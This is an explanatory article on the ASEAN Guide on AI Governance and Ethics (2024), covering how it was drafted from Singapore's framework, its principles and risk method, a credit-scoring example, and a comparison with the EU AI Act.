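# The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (February 2024)

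## How the guide was drafted, 2021 to February 2024

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics is a voluntary document on the responsible use of artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia. The digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed it in Singapore on 2 February 2024. It offers companies seven principles and a method for assessing an AI system's risks, and recommends measures to national governments and ASEAN. It covers what its drafters called "traditional" AI, meaning systems that mainly recommend, filter or predict. They left generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound in response to prompts, largely to later work.

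### ASEAN and its members

ASEAN is a regional organisation founded in 1967. In February 2024 it had ten members (Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam) with a combined population of more than 650 million. Timor-Leste, which attended the February 2024 meeting as an observer, became the eleventh member in October 2025. Under the ASEAN Charter the members decide by consultation and consensus, so in practice a single government can hold up a text. ASEAN has no legislature, and Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* noted in October 2023 that it has no powers to make laws and that its policies are voluntary. Members can bind one another by treaty, and in 2023 they opened negotiations on a Digital Economy Framework Agreement, but they chose non-binding guidance for AI.

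ASEAN's digital sector usually produces guidance. Its members' digital ministers meet about once a year as the ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN), after a preparatory meeting of their senior officials. According to *ASEAN Digital Sector*, a page from ARISE Plus, an EU-funded programme that supports ASEAN integration, the sector tries to narrow development gaps between members by commissioning studies and holding workshops, from which it draws best practices for governments to use at home.

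Those gaps are very wide. ASEAN (2021) compiled the figures below for the *ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025*, its five-year plan for the digital economy. The income and mobile coverage figures are for 2019.

| Member | GDP per head (US$) | 4G mobile coverage (% of population) | Fixed broadband (% of households) | International bandwidth (kbit/s per person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 1,408 | 76 | 1 | 3 |
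| Cambodia | 1,643 | 80 | 6 | 18 |
| Laos | 2,535 | 43 | 7 | 14 |
| Vietnam | 2,715 | 97 | 77 | 66 |
| Philippines | 3,485 | 94 | 19 | 11 |
| Indonesia | 4,136 | 98 | 14 | 22 |
| Thailand | 7,808 | 98 | 51 | 71 |
| Malaysia | 11,415 | 93 | 44 | 56 |
| Brunei | 31,087 | 95 | 69 | 170 |
| Singapore | 65,233 | 100 | 113 | 806 |

Singapore's income per head was about 46 times Myanmar's. Connectivity broadly followed income. The main exception was Vietnam, which was poorer than the Philippines or Indonesia but had several times their share of households on fixed broadband. A common text on AI therefore had to suit governments with very different capacities to supervise companies and very different laws. Reuters noted that members had widely divergent rules on censorship, misinformation and hate speech, which would probably affect any regulation of AI.

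### From the masterplan to the ministers' agreement

The guide began as one of more than 37 "enabling actions" in the masterplan, which are meant to achieve eight desired outcomes. According to the summary in the guide's introduction, Enabling Action 2.7 suggests a regional policy "to deliver best practice guidance on AI governance and ethics". Its number places it under the second desired outcome, which concerns the quality and coverage of broadband infrastructure. The masterplan's timetable covers only actions of high importance and leaves out 2.7, so ASEAN's secretariat and the members commissioning the work could schedule it as they saw fit. AI was a small part of the masterplan, but an appendix lists it among the emerging technologies the plan should address. A later brief from NBR, an American research institute, wrongly says that the masterplan omits AI altogether.

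Work was under way by 2022. Inquirer's *3rd ADGMIN presses for Asean inclusive, human-centric, sustainable digital future*, a Philippine news report, lists AI governance and ethics among the topics of the digital sector's projects for that year's work cycle. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so ASEAN's officials had very probably conceived the project before generative AI became a public concern. This may help to explain why the finished guide deals mainly with older kinds of AI.

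The ministers publicly backed the guide at the third ADGMIN, held on the Philippine island of Boracay on 9 and 10 February 2023. Ivan John Uy of the Philippines chaired the meeting, and Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state from Singapore, was vice-chair. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, published the joint statement. According to MDDI's *The 3rd ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting and Related Meetings at the Philippines* (2023), the ministers noted the completion of an "Artificial Intelligence Landscape Study Report" and welcomed the development of the guide during 2023. They also agreed to meet next in Singapore in early 2024, which set a deadline for the drafters and meant that Singapore would chair the meeting at which the text would come up for approval.

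### Drafting and consultation

ASEAN drafted the guide in private, and most of what is public about the process comes from two Reuters reports. *Southeast Asia to set ‘guardrails’ on AI with new governance code* (Potkin and Wongcha-um, June 2023) draws on interviews with five officials with direct knowledge of the matter. One said drafting was in progress and might finish towards the end of the year, and another expected an announcement at the next ministers' meeting. The officials would not describe the contents, citing the early stage of the talks and the confidentiality of the ASEAN process.

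By October 2023 Reuters had seen a full draft. Three sources told the agency that the draft was circulating among technology companies for comment and that ministers expected to settle it around the end of January. Meta, IBM and Google were among the recipients. Like the final text, the draft was voluntary, provided for periodic review, and included a working group on AI under the digital ministers. It also had no category of unacceptable risk. Technology executives called the hands-off approach friendlier to business, while a European Commission spokesperson told Reuters that the EU wanted similar principles and was not seeking full harmonisation.

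Member governments and large technology companies therefore had a say before the text was final. It is less clear whether ASEAN's dialogue partners, the outside powers with which it has formal relations, also did. China, Japan and the United States sent delegates to the February 2024 meeting, and EU officials had toured Asian capitals in 2023 to promote their own approach to AI, but neither fact shows that ASEAN asked them to comment on the draft. The guide does show some influence from outside documents, because its drafters consulted UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* and the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

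The guide, the ministers' statements and the two Reuters reports do not name any civil society group among those consulted. This is weak evidence that none took part, since the process was confidential and some governments may have held talks at home. The provisions for future consultation are stronger evidence of whom ASEAN intended to involve. ASEAN describes the guide as a "living document" that its own bodies should review "in consultation with industry partners", and it also mentions consulting industry in connection with the proposed working group. Yet the framework behind the masterplan had listed civil society, alongside dialogue partners and technology developers, under the heading of cooperation.

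### The endorsement

The fourth ADGMIN met in Singapore on 1 and 2 February 2024. Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, chaired it, and Prasert Jantararuangthong, Thailand's digital economy minister, was vice-chair. In their joint statement (ASEAN, 2024), the ministers endorsed the guide as setting out "ASEAN's approach towards governing and leveraging the power of AI". They also welcomed the proposal for a working group on AI governance, which would begin with work on generative AI.

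The governments had probably finished the substantive negotiations before the ministers met. Senior officials met on 30 and 31 January, and the joint statement is headed "endorsed as of 31 January 2023", where the year must be a mistake for 2024. If so, the governments had agreed on the text announcing the endorsement a day before the ministers' meeting.

The ministers' language had also changed slightly over the year. At Boracay they had spoken of a need for "policies and regulations" to spur the development of AI and blockchain. In Singapore the corresponding sentence covered emerging technologies in general and used the phrase "policies and guidance". A one-word change in a diplomatic text is weak evidence, but it fits the kind of document the ministers were considering. It also fits the masterplan's mid-term review, which recommended governance standards for AI, among other things. The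 ministers acknowledged the review's recommendations at the same meeting. Work on AI governance, which was not on the 2021 list of priorities, was now near the top of the agenda.

### What officials and reporters said about Singapore's role

Three of the officials who spoke to Potkin and Wongcha-um in June 2023 said that Singapore was leading the talks. A spokesman for the Singaporean ministry said only that, as chair of the 2024 meeting, the country would be "collaborating" with other members to develop the guide. He called the future document a "practical and implementable step to support the trusted deployment" of AI. Eight months later, the ten governments' joint statement used the same phrase to describe the guide, with "tool" in place of "step". The similarity is unsurprising, since Singapore was host and chair.

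Teo (2024) used similar terms in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting*. She said that "for the first time" Singapore had "collaborated with fellow Member States" on such a guide, and she thanked each of them for their support and contributions. She credited other projects to particular countries: a study of digital skills and foreign investment to Laos, a logistics project to Indonesia, and a working group on online scams to Thailand. Individual members evidently bring projects to the group, and the AI guide looks like Singapore's. MDDI's *Singapore chairs 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2024), a press release issued as the meeting opened, lists AI governance first of the two priorities Singapore meant to emphasise.

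### The Singaporean template

The guide's text is stronger evidence than any of these remarks, because large parts of it follow the second edition of Singapore's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), often word for word. Singapore's data-protection regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), published the first edition of this voluntary guidance for companies in January 2019 and the second a year later.

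Both documents divide the governance of AI inside a company into the same four areas, with the same titles. The areas are a company's internal governance, how far people take part in decisions made with AI, "operations management" (which deals with data and models), and communication with the people affected. The short descriptions under the titles also match, including the grammatical error in "a methodology to aid organisations in setting its risk appetite", which appears under the second title in both.

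The ASEAN guide follows PDPC just as closely on human oversight. PDPC distinguished three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the AI only recommends and a person makes each decision. With a human over the loop, the AI acts while a person supervises and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the AI decides and acts "without the option of human override". The ASEAN guide keeps all three, including the quoted phrase. It also keeps PDPC's grid for choosing among them, which plots the severity of a possible harm against its probability, and PDPC's list of further factors, such as whether the harm is reversible. Both texts use the same examples: the doctor who makes the final diagnosis, the shopping site that recommends products by itself, and the stock-picking algorithm that makes investors move as a herd.

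ASEAN describes Annex A of the guide, a questionnaire for assessing the risks of an AI system, as an adaptation of PDPC's *Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations*, which Singapore had produced with the World Economic Forum. The annex's suggestions refer readers to other Singaporean publications, including a guide to data-protection assessments and a framework for data sharing.

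The guide uses the practices of six organisations as examples. Three are Singaporean: the health technology company UCARE.AI, the government's Smart Nation Group and the Ministry of Education. The others are Aboitiz, a Philippine conglomerate; Gojek, an Indonesian ride-hailing and payments company; and the multinational consultancy EY. None is based in the other seven ASEAN member states. UCARE.AI had aligned its practices with Singapore's older Model Framework, so its case illustrates compliance with that document.

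The drafters made many changes and additions to Singapore's framework. PDPC had worked from two broad principles, that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be human-centric, while the ASEAN guide has seven. PDPC had left the effects of AI on employment for separate study, but the guide asks companies to assess these effects before deploying AI at scale and refers them to another PDPC publication for help. The guide sorts systems into minimal, medium and high risk, and distinguishes between developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them. It also makes recommendations to governments, which have no counterpart in Singapore's framework because that framework addresses organisations. Some of the borrowed ideas were not purely Singaporean, because PDPC had revised its framework after Singapore took part in expert groups convened by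 the European Commission and the OECD.

In the guide's conclusion, ASEAN describes the text as "collaboratively developed by all ASEAN member states". Singapore could still have led the work if "developed" includes commenting and consenting as well as writing. Every government had to accept the result, and Teo's thanks suggest that each contributed something. Without the successive drafts, outsiders can't tell which additions came from Indonesian or Vietnamese officials and which from Singaporean ones. Most likely, Singapore supplied the template and wrote the drafts, and the other nine members amended and approved them.

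Adapting Singapore's framework was practical because the text had already been tested, and starting afresh among ten governments could have taken far longer than a year. But it was less well suited to the rest of the region, since PDPC wrote it for organisations "deploying AI solutions at scale" in the region's richest and best-connected economy. The ASEAN guide recognises part of this problem. It says that a central ethics board may be too onerous for smaller companies and advises deployers to allow for differing levels of digital maturity across the region, but it leaves each organisation to work out how.

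## What the guide asks of companies

### Scope and legal status

The guide advises organisations that design, develop or deploy traditional AI "in commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". This wording clearly excludes military systems, but it is unclear whether it also excludes dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Most of the advice is for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, whether they built it themselves or got it from a supplier.

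The guide is voluntary and does not change anyone's rights or obligations under national law, so a company that follows every recommendation can still break the law. It sets no penalties and offers no certificate of compliance. Parts of it could gain legal force only indirectly, for example if a government copied them into regulation or a deployer wrote them into a contract with a developer.

The guide's list of definitions does not include traditional AI, though a later passage contrasts it with generative AI. Frontier Enterprise reported that Lee Wan Sie, a director at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, called the guide's focus on traditional AI a limitation.

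One of the guide's use cases falls outside this scope. Singapore's Smart Nation Group wrote rules for government teams building products on large language models, which generate text. Teams may experiment freely, but need approval from a central workgroup before testing a product with outside users and again before full release. The rules treat tools that retrieve facts as riskier than writing aids, and public products as riskier than internal ones. The guide presumably includes this case because this kind of staged review could be useful for any AI system.

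### The seven principles

The first principle is transparency and explainability. Deployers should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, what data it uses, what it is for and how much it influences decisions. A shopping site, for instance, should say that it bases recommendations on past purchases. Developers and deployers should explain in simple terms how a system reaches its results. If a model predicts cardiac arrest, doctors should learn which factors, such as age or blood pressure, most affected the prediction.

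Some models are "black boxes", whose workings even experts cannot readily explain. For these, ASEAN suggests explaining the effects of a decision instead, or offering evidence of the system's quality. A deployer can show that the system gives the same result for the same input, keep an audit trail, or publish a model card, a short document on a model's intended use and tested performance. These substitutes are useful to an auditor but may not help the person affected, since a model can give consistent results and still reject an applicant for a bad reason.

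Under fairness and equity, deployers should test systems regularly for bias and correct what they find. Training data should be diverse and representative. A system for schools, for example, should be trained on data from students of different genders and ethnicities. Companies should avoid basing decisions on characteristics such as ethnicity, but the guide encourages them to use those characteristics when checking results for bias. It sets no limit on how far results may differ between groups. Singapore's older framework gives an example of such a limit. PDPC describes how the recruitment company pymetrics applied an American rule that the selection rate for a protected group must be at least 80% of the majority's.

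The security and safety principle covers both accidents and attacks. The guide asks deployers to assess risks before launch and to make sure that a person can intervene or that the system can shut itself down safely. For example, the driver of an autonomous car should be able to take back control easily. The guide recommends encryption, access controls, penetration tests and an incident response plan to deal with attacks. It also mentions threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data.

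Human-centricity means that AI should benefit people and not exploit the vulnerable. The most concrete advice under this principle is to avoid "dark patterns", designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as default settings that share their data. Deployers can also try a system on a small, varied group of internal users before releasing it. When AI changes employees' work, deployers should explain the change, offer training and try to redesign jobs so that the technology adds to workers' skills and does not make them redundant.

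On privacy and data governance, the guide starts from existing law and names data-protection laws in six of the ten member states. It asks companies to obtain consent or have another legal basis for using personal data, and to collect no more than they need. The guide recommends data-protection impact assessments but warns that they are too narrow to cover all of an AI system's risks. It also suggests technical measures such as differential privacy, which makes small changes to data so that outsiders cannot identify individuals.

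Under the principle of accountability and integrity, deployers are answerable for the decisions of their AI systems. They should set clear reporting lines and, at a minimum, document and correct errors. When a deployer buys a system, the guide advises the deployer and the supplier to allocate liability by contract "in a manner agreed between parties". This is practical, but a small deployer may have little power to negotiate with a large supplier, and the people affected by the system are not party to the contract.

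Under the last principle, robustness and reliability, systems should perform consistently and handle errors and unexpected inputs. Deployers should test them rigorously before launch, including with deliberately difficult inputs, and keep monitoring them afterwards, because performance can decline as real-world data drifts from the training data.

The guide allows exceptions to several of these principles. A company need not reveal how a fraud-detection system works, because criminals could use the information to evade it. DBS, a Singaporean bank, was already following a similar practice. According to PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*, a collection of company examples, DBS does not publish details of its model for filtering money-laundering alerts, though it explains the model to regulators. Companies may also protect trade secrets, such as the trading algorithm of an automated investment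 adviser, and the guide recommends anonymised data only where this does not reduce a model's quality. There are plausible reasons for all these exceptions, but the company that benefits from an exception also decides whether it applies.

### The four-part framework

The guide asks companies to apply its principles in the four areas that ASEAN adopted from Singapore. The first is internal governance. A company can set up an ethics board with members from fields such as law, technology and philosophy, or adapt its existing risk committees. Riskier cases should go to people with more authority. The Philippine conglomerate Aboitiz has a management committee, including the heads of data, security and risk, that vets all AI-related processes and decisions.

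The second area, human involvement, contains the risk method described below. The third and longest, operations management, follows a system through five stages: defining the problem, collecting and processing data, building the model, analysing its results, and deploying and monitoring it. Each stage includes questions for the project team. The law firm Linklaters' *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance and ethics* highlights these questions as a difference from Singapore's framework. For the data stage, the guide lists six kinds of bias. One is proxy bias, where a company removes a characteristic such as race from its data but leaves in another that correlates with it. The guide also asks companies to estimate a system's energy use and reduce it where needed.

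The use cases are most specific about operations. Gojek, the Indonesian ride-hailing company, tests its models on a fixed set of data before release and then tracks their accuracy in use. Singapore's education ministry receives monthly reports on a system that recommends learning materials to students. UCARE.AI, which predicts hospital bills, has two data scientists lead separate attempts to build the same model and asks medical advisers to check the results. The guide puts the accuracy of UCARE.AI's predictions at 82% in four Singapore hospitals but does not define an accurate prediction.

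The UCARE.AI case also presents "objective and consistent machine predictions" as a remedy for human bias, although the guide warns elsewhere that models can absorb human bias from their data. None of the six cases describes an abandoned project or a harm that the organisation had to correct, so they are better as illustrations of procedure than as evidence that the procedures work.

The fourth area is communication with the people affected. Deployers should disclose their use of AI, provide channels for feedback and correct inaccurate personal data. If a fully automated decision may significantly affect someone, the guide calls it "reasonable" to let a human review it. Deployers can also consider letting users opt out, taking into account the risk to the user, whether the decision is reversible, and the cost of running a second system in parallel. The Gojek example is weak because it relies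 on "implicit feedback" from how customers respond to promotions. The company can learn from this whether a discount worked, but customers get no way to complain.

### The risk method

A company begins the risk assessment by stating what the system is for. It then estimates the severity and the probability of harm, each as low or high, which places the system in one of four cells in a grid. Relevant harms include those to people's lives, livelihoods and privacy, and to the integrity of markets. The company also considers how many people the system could affect, but the grid has no axis for this.

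The guide next asks companies to assign each system a risk level. Minimal-risk systems have a low severity and probability of harm. They may run with little human intervention, although users should still know about them. Medium-risk systems need either full or supervisory human control, depending on the system and the industry. High-risk systems have "high severity of harm and/or high probability of harm", and humans should control them closely.

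Finally, the company chooses one of the three forms of human involvement that ASEAN took from PDPC: in the loop, over the loop or out of the loop. The guide warns that people in the loop who approve a system's outputs all day may come to do so automatically and miss its occasional errors. They therefore need enough time and information to disagree with the system.

The definition of high risk causes a problem. If either high severity or high probability is enough, three of the four cells are high-risk, the remaining one is minimal, and none is left for medium risk. Replacing "and/or" with "and" would solve this:

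| Severity of harm | Probability of harm | Risk level as written ("and/or") | Risk level if both must be high ("and") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Minimal | Minimal |
| Low | High | High | Medium |
| High | Low | High | Medium |
| High | High | High | High |

The second reading fits the guide's advice elsewhere to keep a human in the loop for systems with "high severity and probability of harm". The ASEAN Magazine's *The ASEAN Economic Community Digest* (2024), ASEAN's own summary, repeats that advice, including the word "and". The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* instead says that the guide recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems. Under the literal definition, that recommendation would cover far more systems, including some for which the guide considers a human in the loop impractical, such as driverless vehicles.

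The problem probably arose when ASEAN added three risk levels to a grid that had worked without them. PDPC illustrated the grid with an online shop that recommends food. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer can ignore it. PDPC therefore concluded that the shop needed no human in the process, however often its recommendations were bad. Under ASEAN's literal wording, a shop that often made bad recommendations would be running a high-risk system. Even under the "and" reading, the system would be medium-risk and need some human control. Yet ASEAN also uses product recommendations as its example of a system that can run without human control.

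A company could instead treat severity and probability as continuous scales and put medium risk somewhere in the middle. But the guide sets no numerical thresholds and has no list of high-risk uses, as *AI Laws and Guidelines Around the World* (Tomofuji, 2026) points out. ASEAN's reason is that harm varies by sector. A single figure would indeed hardly suit both a hospital and a clothes shop, but separate thresholds for each sector would meet this objection. *From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024) similarly suggests classifying systems by relative harm or by the amount of sensitive data they collect, or applying the guidelines more strictly in industries such as finance and healthcare.

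Besides risk, companies may consider whether human involvement is feasible. The guide notes that nobody could approve each trade in high-speed financial trading. This is realistic, but it means a dangerous system may end up with less human control than a harmless one because it runs faster.

### An example: credit scoring

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to score 100,000 applications for personal loans in a year. The bank refuses 20,000 of them, including 2,000 from people who would have repaid, so it wrongly refuses 2% of all applicants. The figures in this example are illustrative except where a source is named.

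The bank first has to decide whether the probability of harm is low or high. The chance that it will wrongly refuse a given applicant is 2%, but one in ten of its refusals is wrong, and it is practically certain that the system will harm somebody. The guide does not specify which of these figures to use. How to rate severity is equally unclear, because the harm depends on the applicant's circumstances and on whether other banks would lend to them. Someone who wanted a loan for a holiday may lose little, while someone who needed it to keep a business running could lose their livelihood.

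If the bank rates both severity and probability low, the system is minimal-risk and can decide by itself. If it rates severity high and probability low, the system is high-risk under the guide's literal wording and medium-risk under the "and" reading. A conscientious bank could therefore reach any of the three levels. The EU's AI Act avoids this uncertainty by listing most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

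The choice has a large effect on staffing costs. If an employee spent ten minutes on each application, reviewing all 100,000 would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten full-time staff. Reviewing only the 20,000 refusals would take about two full-time staff. Either approach would give the 2,000 wrongly refused applicants a second chance, but only if the reviewers were willing to overrule the model's score. If they always accepted its recommendation, the bank would pay for the reviews and still refuse the same applicants.

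HSBC chose to keep humans in the loop. According to PDPC, a neural network sorts applicants into risk tiers, and staff consider the score alongside debts, income and credit history before deciding. A customer's appeal can trigger a review of how the model produced the score. A bank that relied on appeals alone would catch fewer mistakes. If one in ten of the 2,000 wrongly refused applicants appealed, and every appeal succeeded, 1,800 would still go without a loan.

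The bank would record its reasoning in Annex A, the guide's risk questionnaire. Of the 39 questions, 23 are on operations and four each are on objectives, internal governance, human involvement and communication. Most come with a list of practices to consider. The first four cover the system's purpose, its costs and benefits, and its fit with the bank's values and strategy. The next four cover who oversees the system, whether senior management takes part, and whether staff have clear roles and training. The bank would then estimate the severity and probability of harm, choose a level of human involvement and plan how to monitor the system. A question about taking control of safety-critical systems would probably not apply.

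The questions on operations are the most demanding. One is whether the data fully represents the environment where the system will operate. This is difficult for a lender to answer, because its records show whether borrowers repaid but not whether rejected applicants would have. The bank in this example could not observe its 2,000 mistakes directly. It might estimate them by lending to a random sample of applicants whom the model would reject, but Annex A does not suggest this.

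Another question is whether the bank will test the system on different demographic groups, since an average can hide large differences between them. If the bank wrongly refused 1% of 75,000 applicants from cities and 5% of 25,000 from rural areas, the overall rate would still be 2%. Rural applicants would make up a quarter of the total but 1,250 of the 2,000 people wrongly refused. The guide would advise the bank to correct such a pattern, but it lets the bank decide how large a gap is acceptable. Dropping addresses from the data might not be enough, since another variable could act as a proxy for them.

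The bank should also be able to explain its refusals. The guide suggests telling an applicant what would have changed the result, for instance that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. National law may require less. CNPLaw's *Examining the Exceptions to the Access Obligation* (2021) discusses a case in which a credit card applicant asked HSBC for the opinion data behind its decision. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission held that the country's data-protection act allowed the bank to withhold it.

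The last four questions cover the people affected by the system, disclosure, opting out and feedback. Under the guide, the bank should tell applicants about the model and give them a contact for complaints. If a separate manual process would be too costly, the bank could refuse to let them opt out, but it should still seek their feedback.

Annex A has no scoring system or pass mark. The guide recommends keeping the completed assessment for audits and possible challenges, but it does not ask the bank to publish it or send it to a regulator. The bank could record an estimate of 2,000 wrongful refusals a year, judge the harm to be low, and let the model decide every application.

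## How the guide differs from the EU AI Act, and how it was received

### Early reactions to the draft

In October 2023 Reuters presented the draft guide as a setback for the European Union. The EU was negotiating its AI Act, a binding law, and its officials had toured Asia that year to persuade governments to follow its lead. The EU's data-protection rules had already become a template for other major economies. But senior officials in three ASEAN countries told Reuters that the EU had pushed for regulation before anyone fully understood AI's benefits and harms. Japan and South Korea also favoured lighter rules.

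The same report called ASEAN's approach "business-friendly", a label that later commentators took up. Technology executives liked the approach because it limited compliance costs in a region where local laws were already complex. Stephen Braim, IBM's vice-president for government affairs in Asia, was pleased that the draft aligned with the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies like IBM would have had to pay to comply with stricter rules, so their approval is not evidence that the guide protects the public well.

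"Setback" was probably too strong a word. ASEAN had no power to adopt its own AI Act, and the guide left each government free to follow the EU's example at home. The European Commission was asking only for similar principles, and Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digitalisation minister, thought the two sides could bridge their differences on human rights. The EU may also have commented on the text, since Fong writes that ASEAN sought the views of its dialogue partners, which include the EU.

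### The two texts compared

According to the US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies in the region, the EU approved the technical details of its AI Act on 2 February 2024, the same day ASEAN's ministers endorsed the guide.

| | ASEAN guide | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding |
| Banned uses | None | Nine practices |
| Who classifies risk | Each company | Legislators, through lists of high-risk uses that companies apply |
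| Duties | Recommendations, mostly for deployers | Legal duties, heaviest for developers of high-risk systems |
| Enforcement | None | National authorities and the EU's AI Office |
| Highest fine | None | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Cultural differences | Companies should consider local norms | Largely the same rules in all 27 member states |

The Act also binds some companies in Southeast Asia. Article 2 covers developers in any country who put AI systems on the EU market, according to the text reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An Indonesian company that sells an AI recruitment tool in Germany will have to meet the EU's standards, whatever ASEAN recommends.

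*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists the nine banned practices. One is social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character over time and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. If a company rated people by their social media posts and sold the ratings to landlords, the EU would very probably treat this as illegal. A company following ASEAN's guide would assess the risk, presumably rate it high, and put a human in charge of the decisions. The guide's principles of fairness and human-centricity would give the company reasons to abandon the product, but the guide names no use that a company should rule out from the start.

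EU legislators decide which uses are high-risk, but companies still have to judge whether their own systems fit the description. For example, a component can count as a safety component because its developer intends it to prevent harm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, leaves the developer to determine that purpose.

The difference in enforcement is much greater. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the Act's highest fines are for banned practices. For the systems it supervises directly, the AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies, and must publish its decisions with the parties' names.

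The guide advises deployers to consider each country's norms and values, since a product or topic may be acceptable in one country and offensive in another. This could help a company avoid insulting a religious minority, but it could also make censorship easier to accept. Reuters gave the example of Thailand, which has laws against criticising its monarchy. The guide also tells companies to obey national law.

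### What EU law requires of a credit-scoring system

The Act lists most credit scoring as high-risk, so a bank in the EU cannot choose the system's risk level itself, as it could under the guide. If the bank builds its own model, it has the duties of both a developer and a deployer.

As the developer, the bank must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Its data must meet quality criteria, and it must write technical documentation that lets regulators check compliance. Before using the system, the bank must also assess whether it conforms to the law. For credit scoring, the bank does this assessment itself, so the EU relies on companies' own checks here too.

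As the deployer, the bank must assign competent staff to oversee the model and must tell applicants that it is using one. Before first using the system, the bank must assess the effects on fundamental rights and send the results to the regulator. Rejected applicants can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision.

Annex A of the guide covers many of the same subjects, but EU regulators can demand the documentation and fine the bank for anything missing from it.

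The EU is stricter than ASEAN about the data companies may use to test for bias. A bank may need data on ethnicity or health to find out whether its model discriminates. ASEAN encourages companies to use protected characteristics for this purpose. Under the amended Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, companies may use such sensitive data only exceptionally, when other data would not be enough, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Neither the Act nor the guide sets a numerical limit on how far error rates may differ between groups.

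Mills reports a Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. If that held for credit scoring, the first-year cost per application would be about €0.24 to €0.40 for a bank with 100,000 applications a year and about €24 to €40 for a lender with 1,000.

### The EU's timetable in December 2026

The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the changes made in 2026.

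| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules apply, and enforcement begins for the rules already in effect |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban applies, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
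| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk uses such as credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The EU postponed the last two steps in July 2026, saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and assess AI systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

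The delay also creates a loophole for private companies. A scoring model that a bank launches before 2 December 2027 will fall under the high-risk rules only if the bank later changes the model's design significantly.

European banks welcomed the delay, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) says she thinks the Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only bought itself time. ASEAN's officials had a point about timing, since the EU set legal duties before companies had the standards to meet them. But the delay is not evidence that the duties are mistaken, and the EU added a ban in the same regulation.

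### Shared principles

The guide and the Act both draw on the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. ASEAN's drafters consulted these guidelines, and the preamble to the Act refers to them. The guidelines are voluntary, like ASEAN's guide, and set out seven requirements.

| EU guidelines (2019) | Closest principle in the ASEAN guide (2024) |
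|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human-centricity |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security and safety; robustness and reliability |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy and data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness and equity |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Human-centricity, in part |
| Accountability | Accountability and integrity |

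ASEAN and the EU differ far more on legal force than on principles. One principle has the same title in both lists, and most of the other titles are close. ASEAN covers human oversight mainly in its risk method, and energy use in its advice on operations. The largest difference in substance is that the EU's experts started from fundamental rights, while ASEAN refers more loosely to "human-centred values" and well-being.

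### Does light guidance suit the region?

Most supporters of the guide cite the region's diversity. The US-ASEAN Business Council called ASEAN's view of AI "pragmatic as opposed to fear-based" and noted that members differ in digital readiness and institutional capacity. In the National Law Review's *ASEAN Publishes Multipurpose AI Governance Guide* (2024), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs considered guidance a "healthy balance" for a region where many markets are at an early stage of digital development. In a July bulletin for businesses, ASEAN (2024) compared its guide with "market-driven" governance in the United States and "state-driven" regulation in China.

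Fong, an economist at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, agreed in June 2024 that a more ambitious text "would miss the mark". By her account, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had specific AI governance policies. Cambodia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Vietnam had mentioned the subject in broader plans, and Brunei and Laos had done neither. She valued the guide for giving all ten countries an initial basis for discussion, but warned that its flexibility could make it ineffective.

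The differences among the ten countries are a good argument against a single binding law for all of them, but a weaker argument for voluntary rules within each country. A government with few AI experts might find it easier to enforce a short list of bans than to persuade companies to complete a 39-question assessment.

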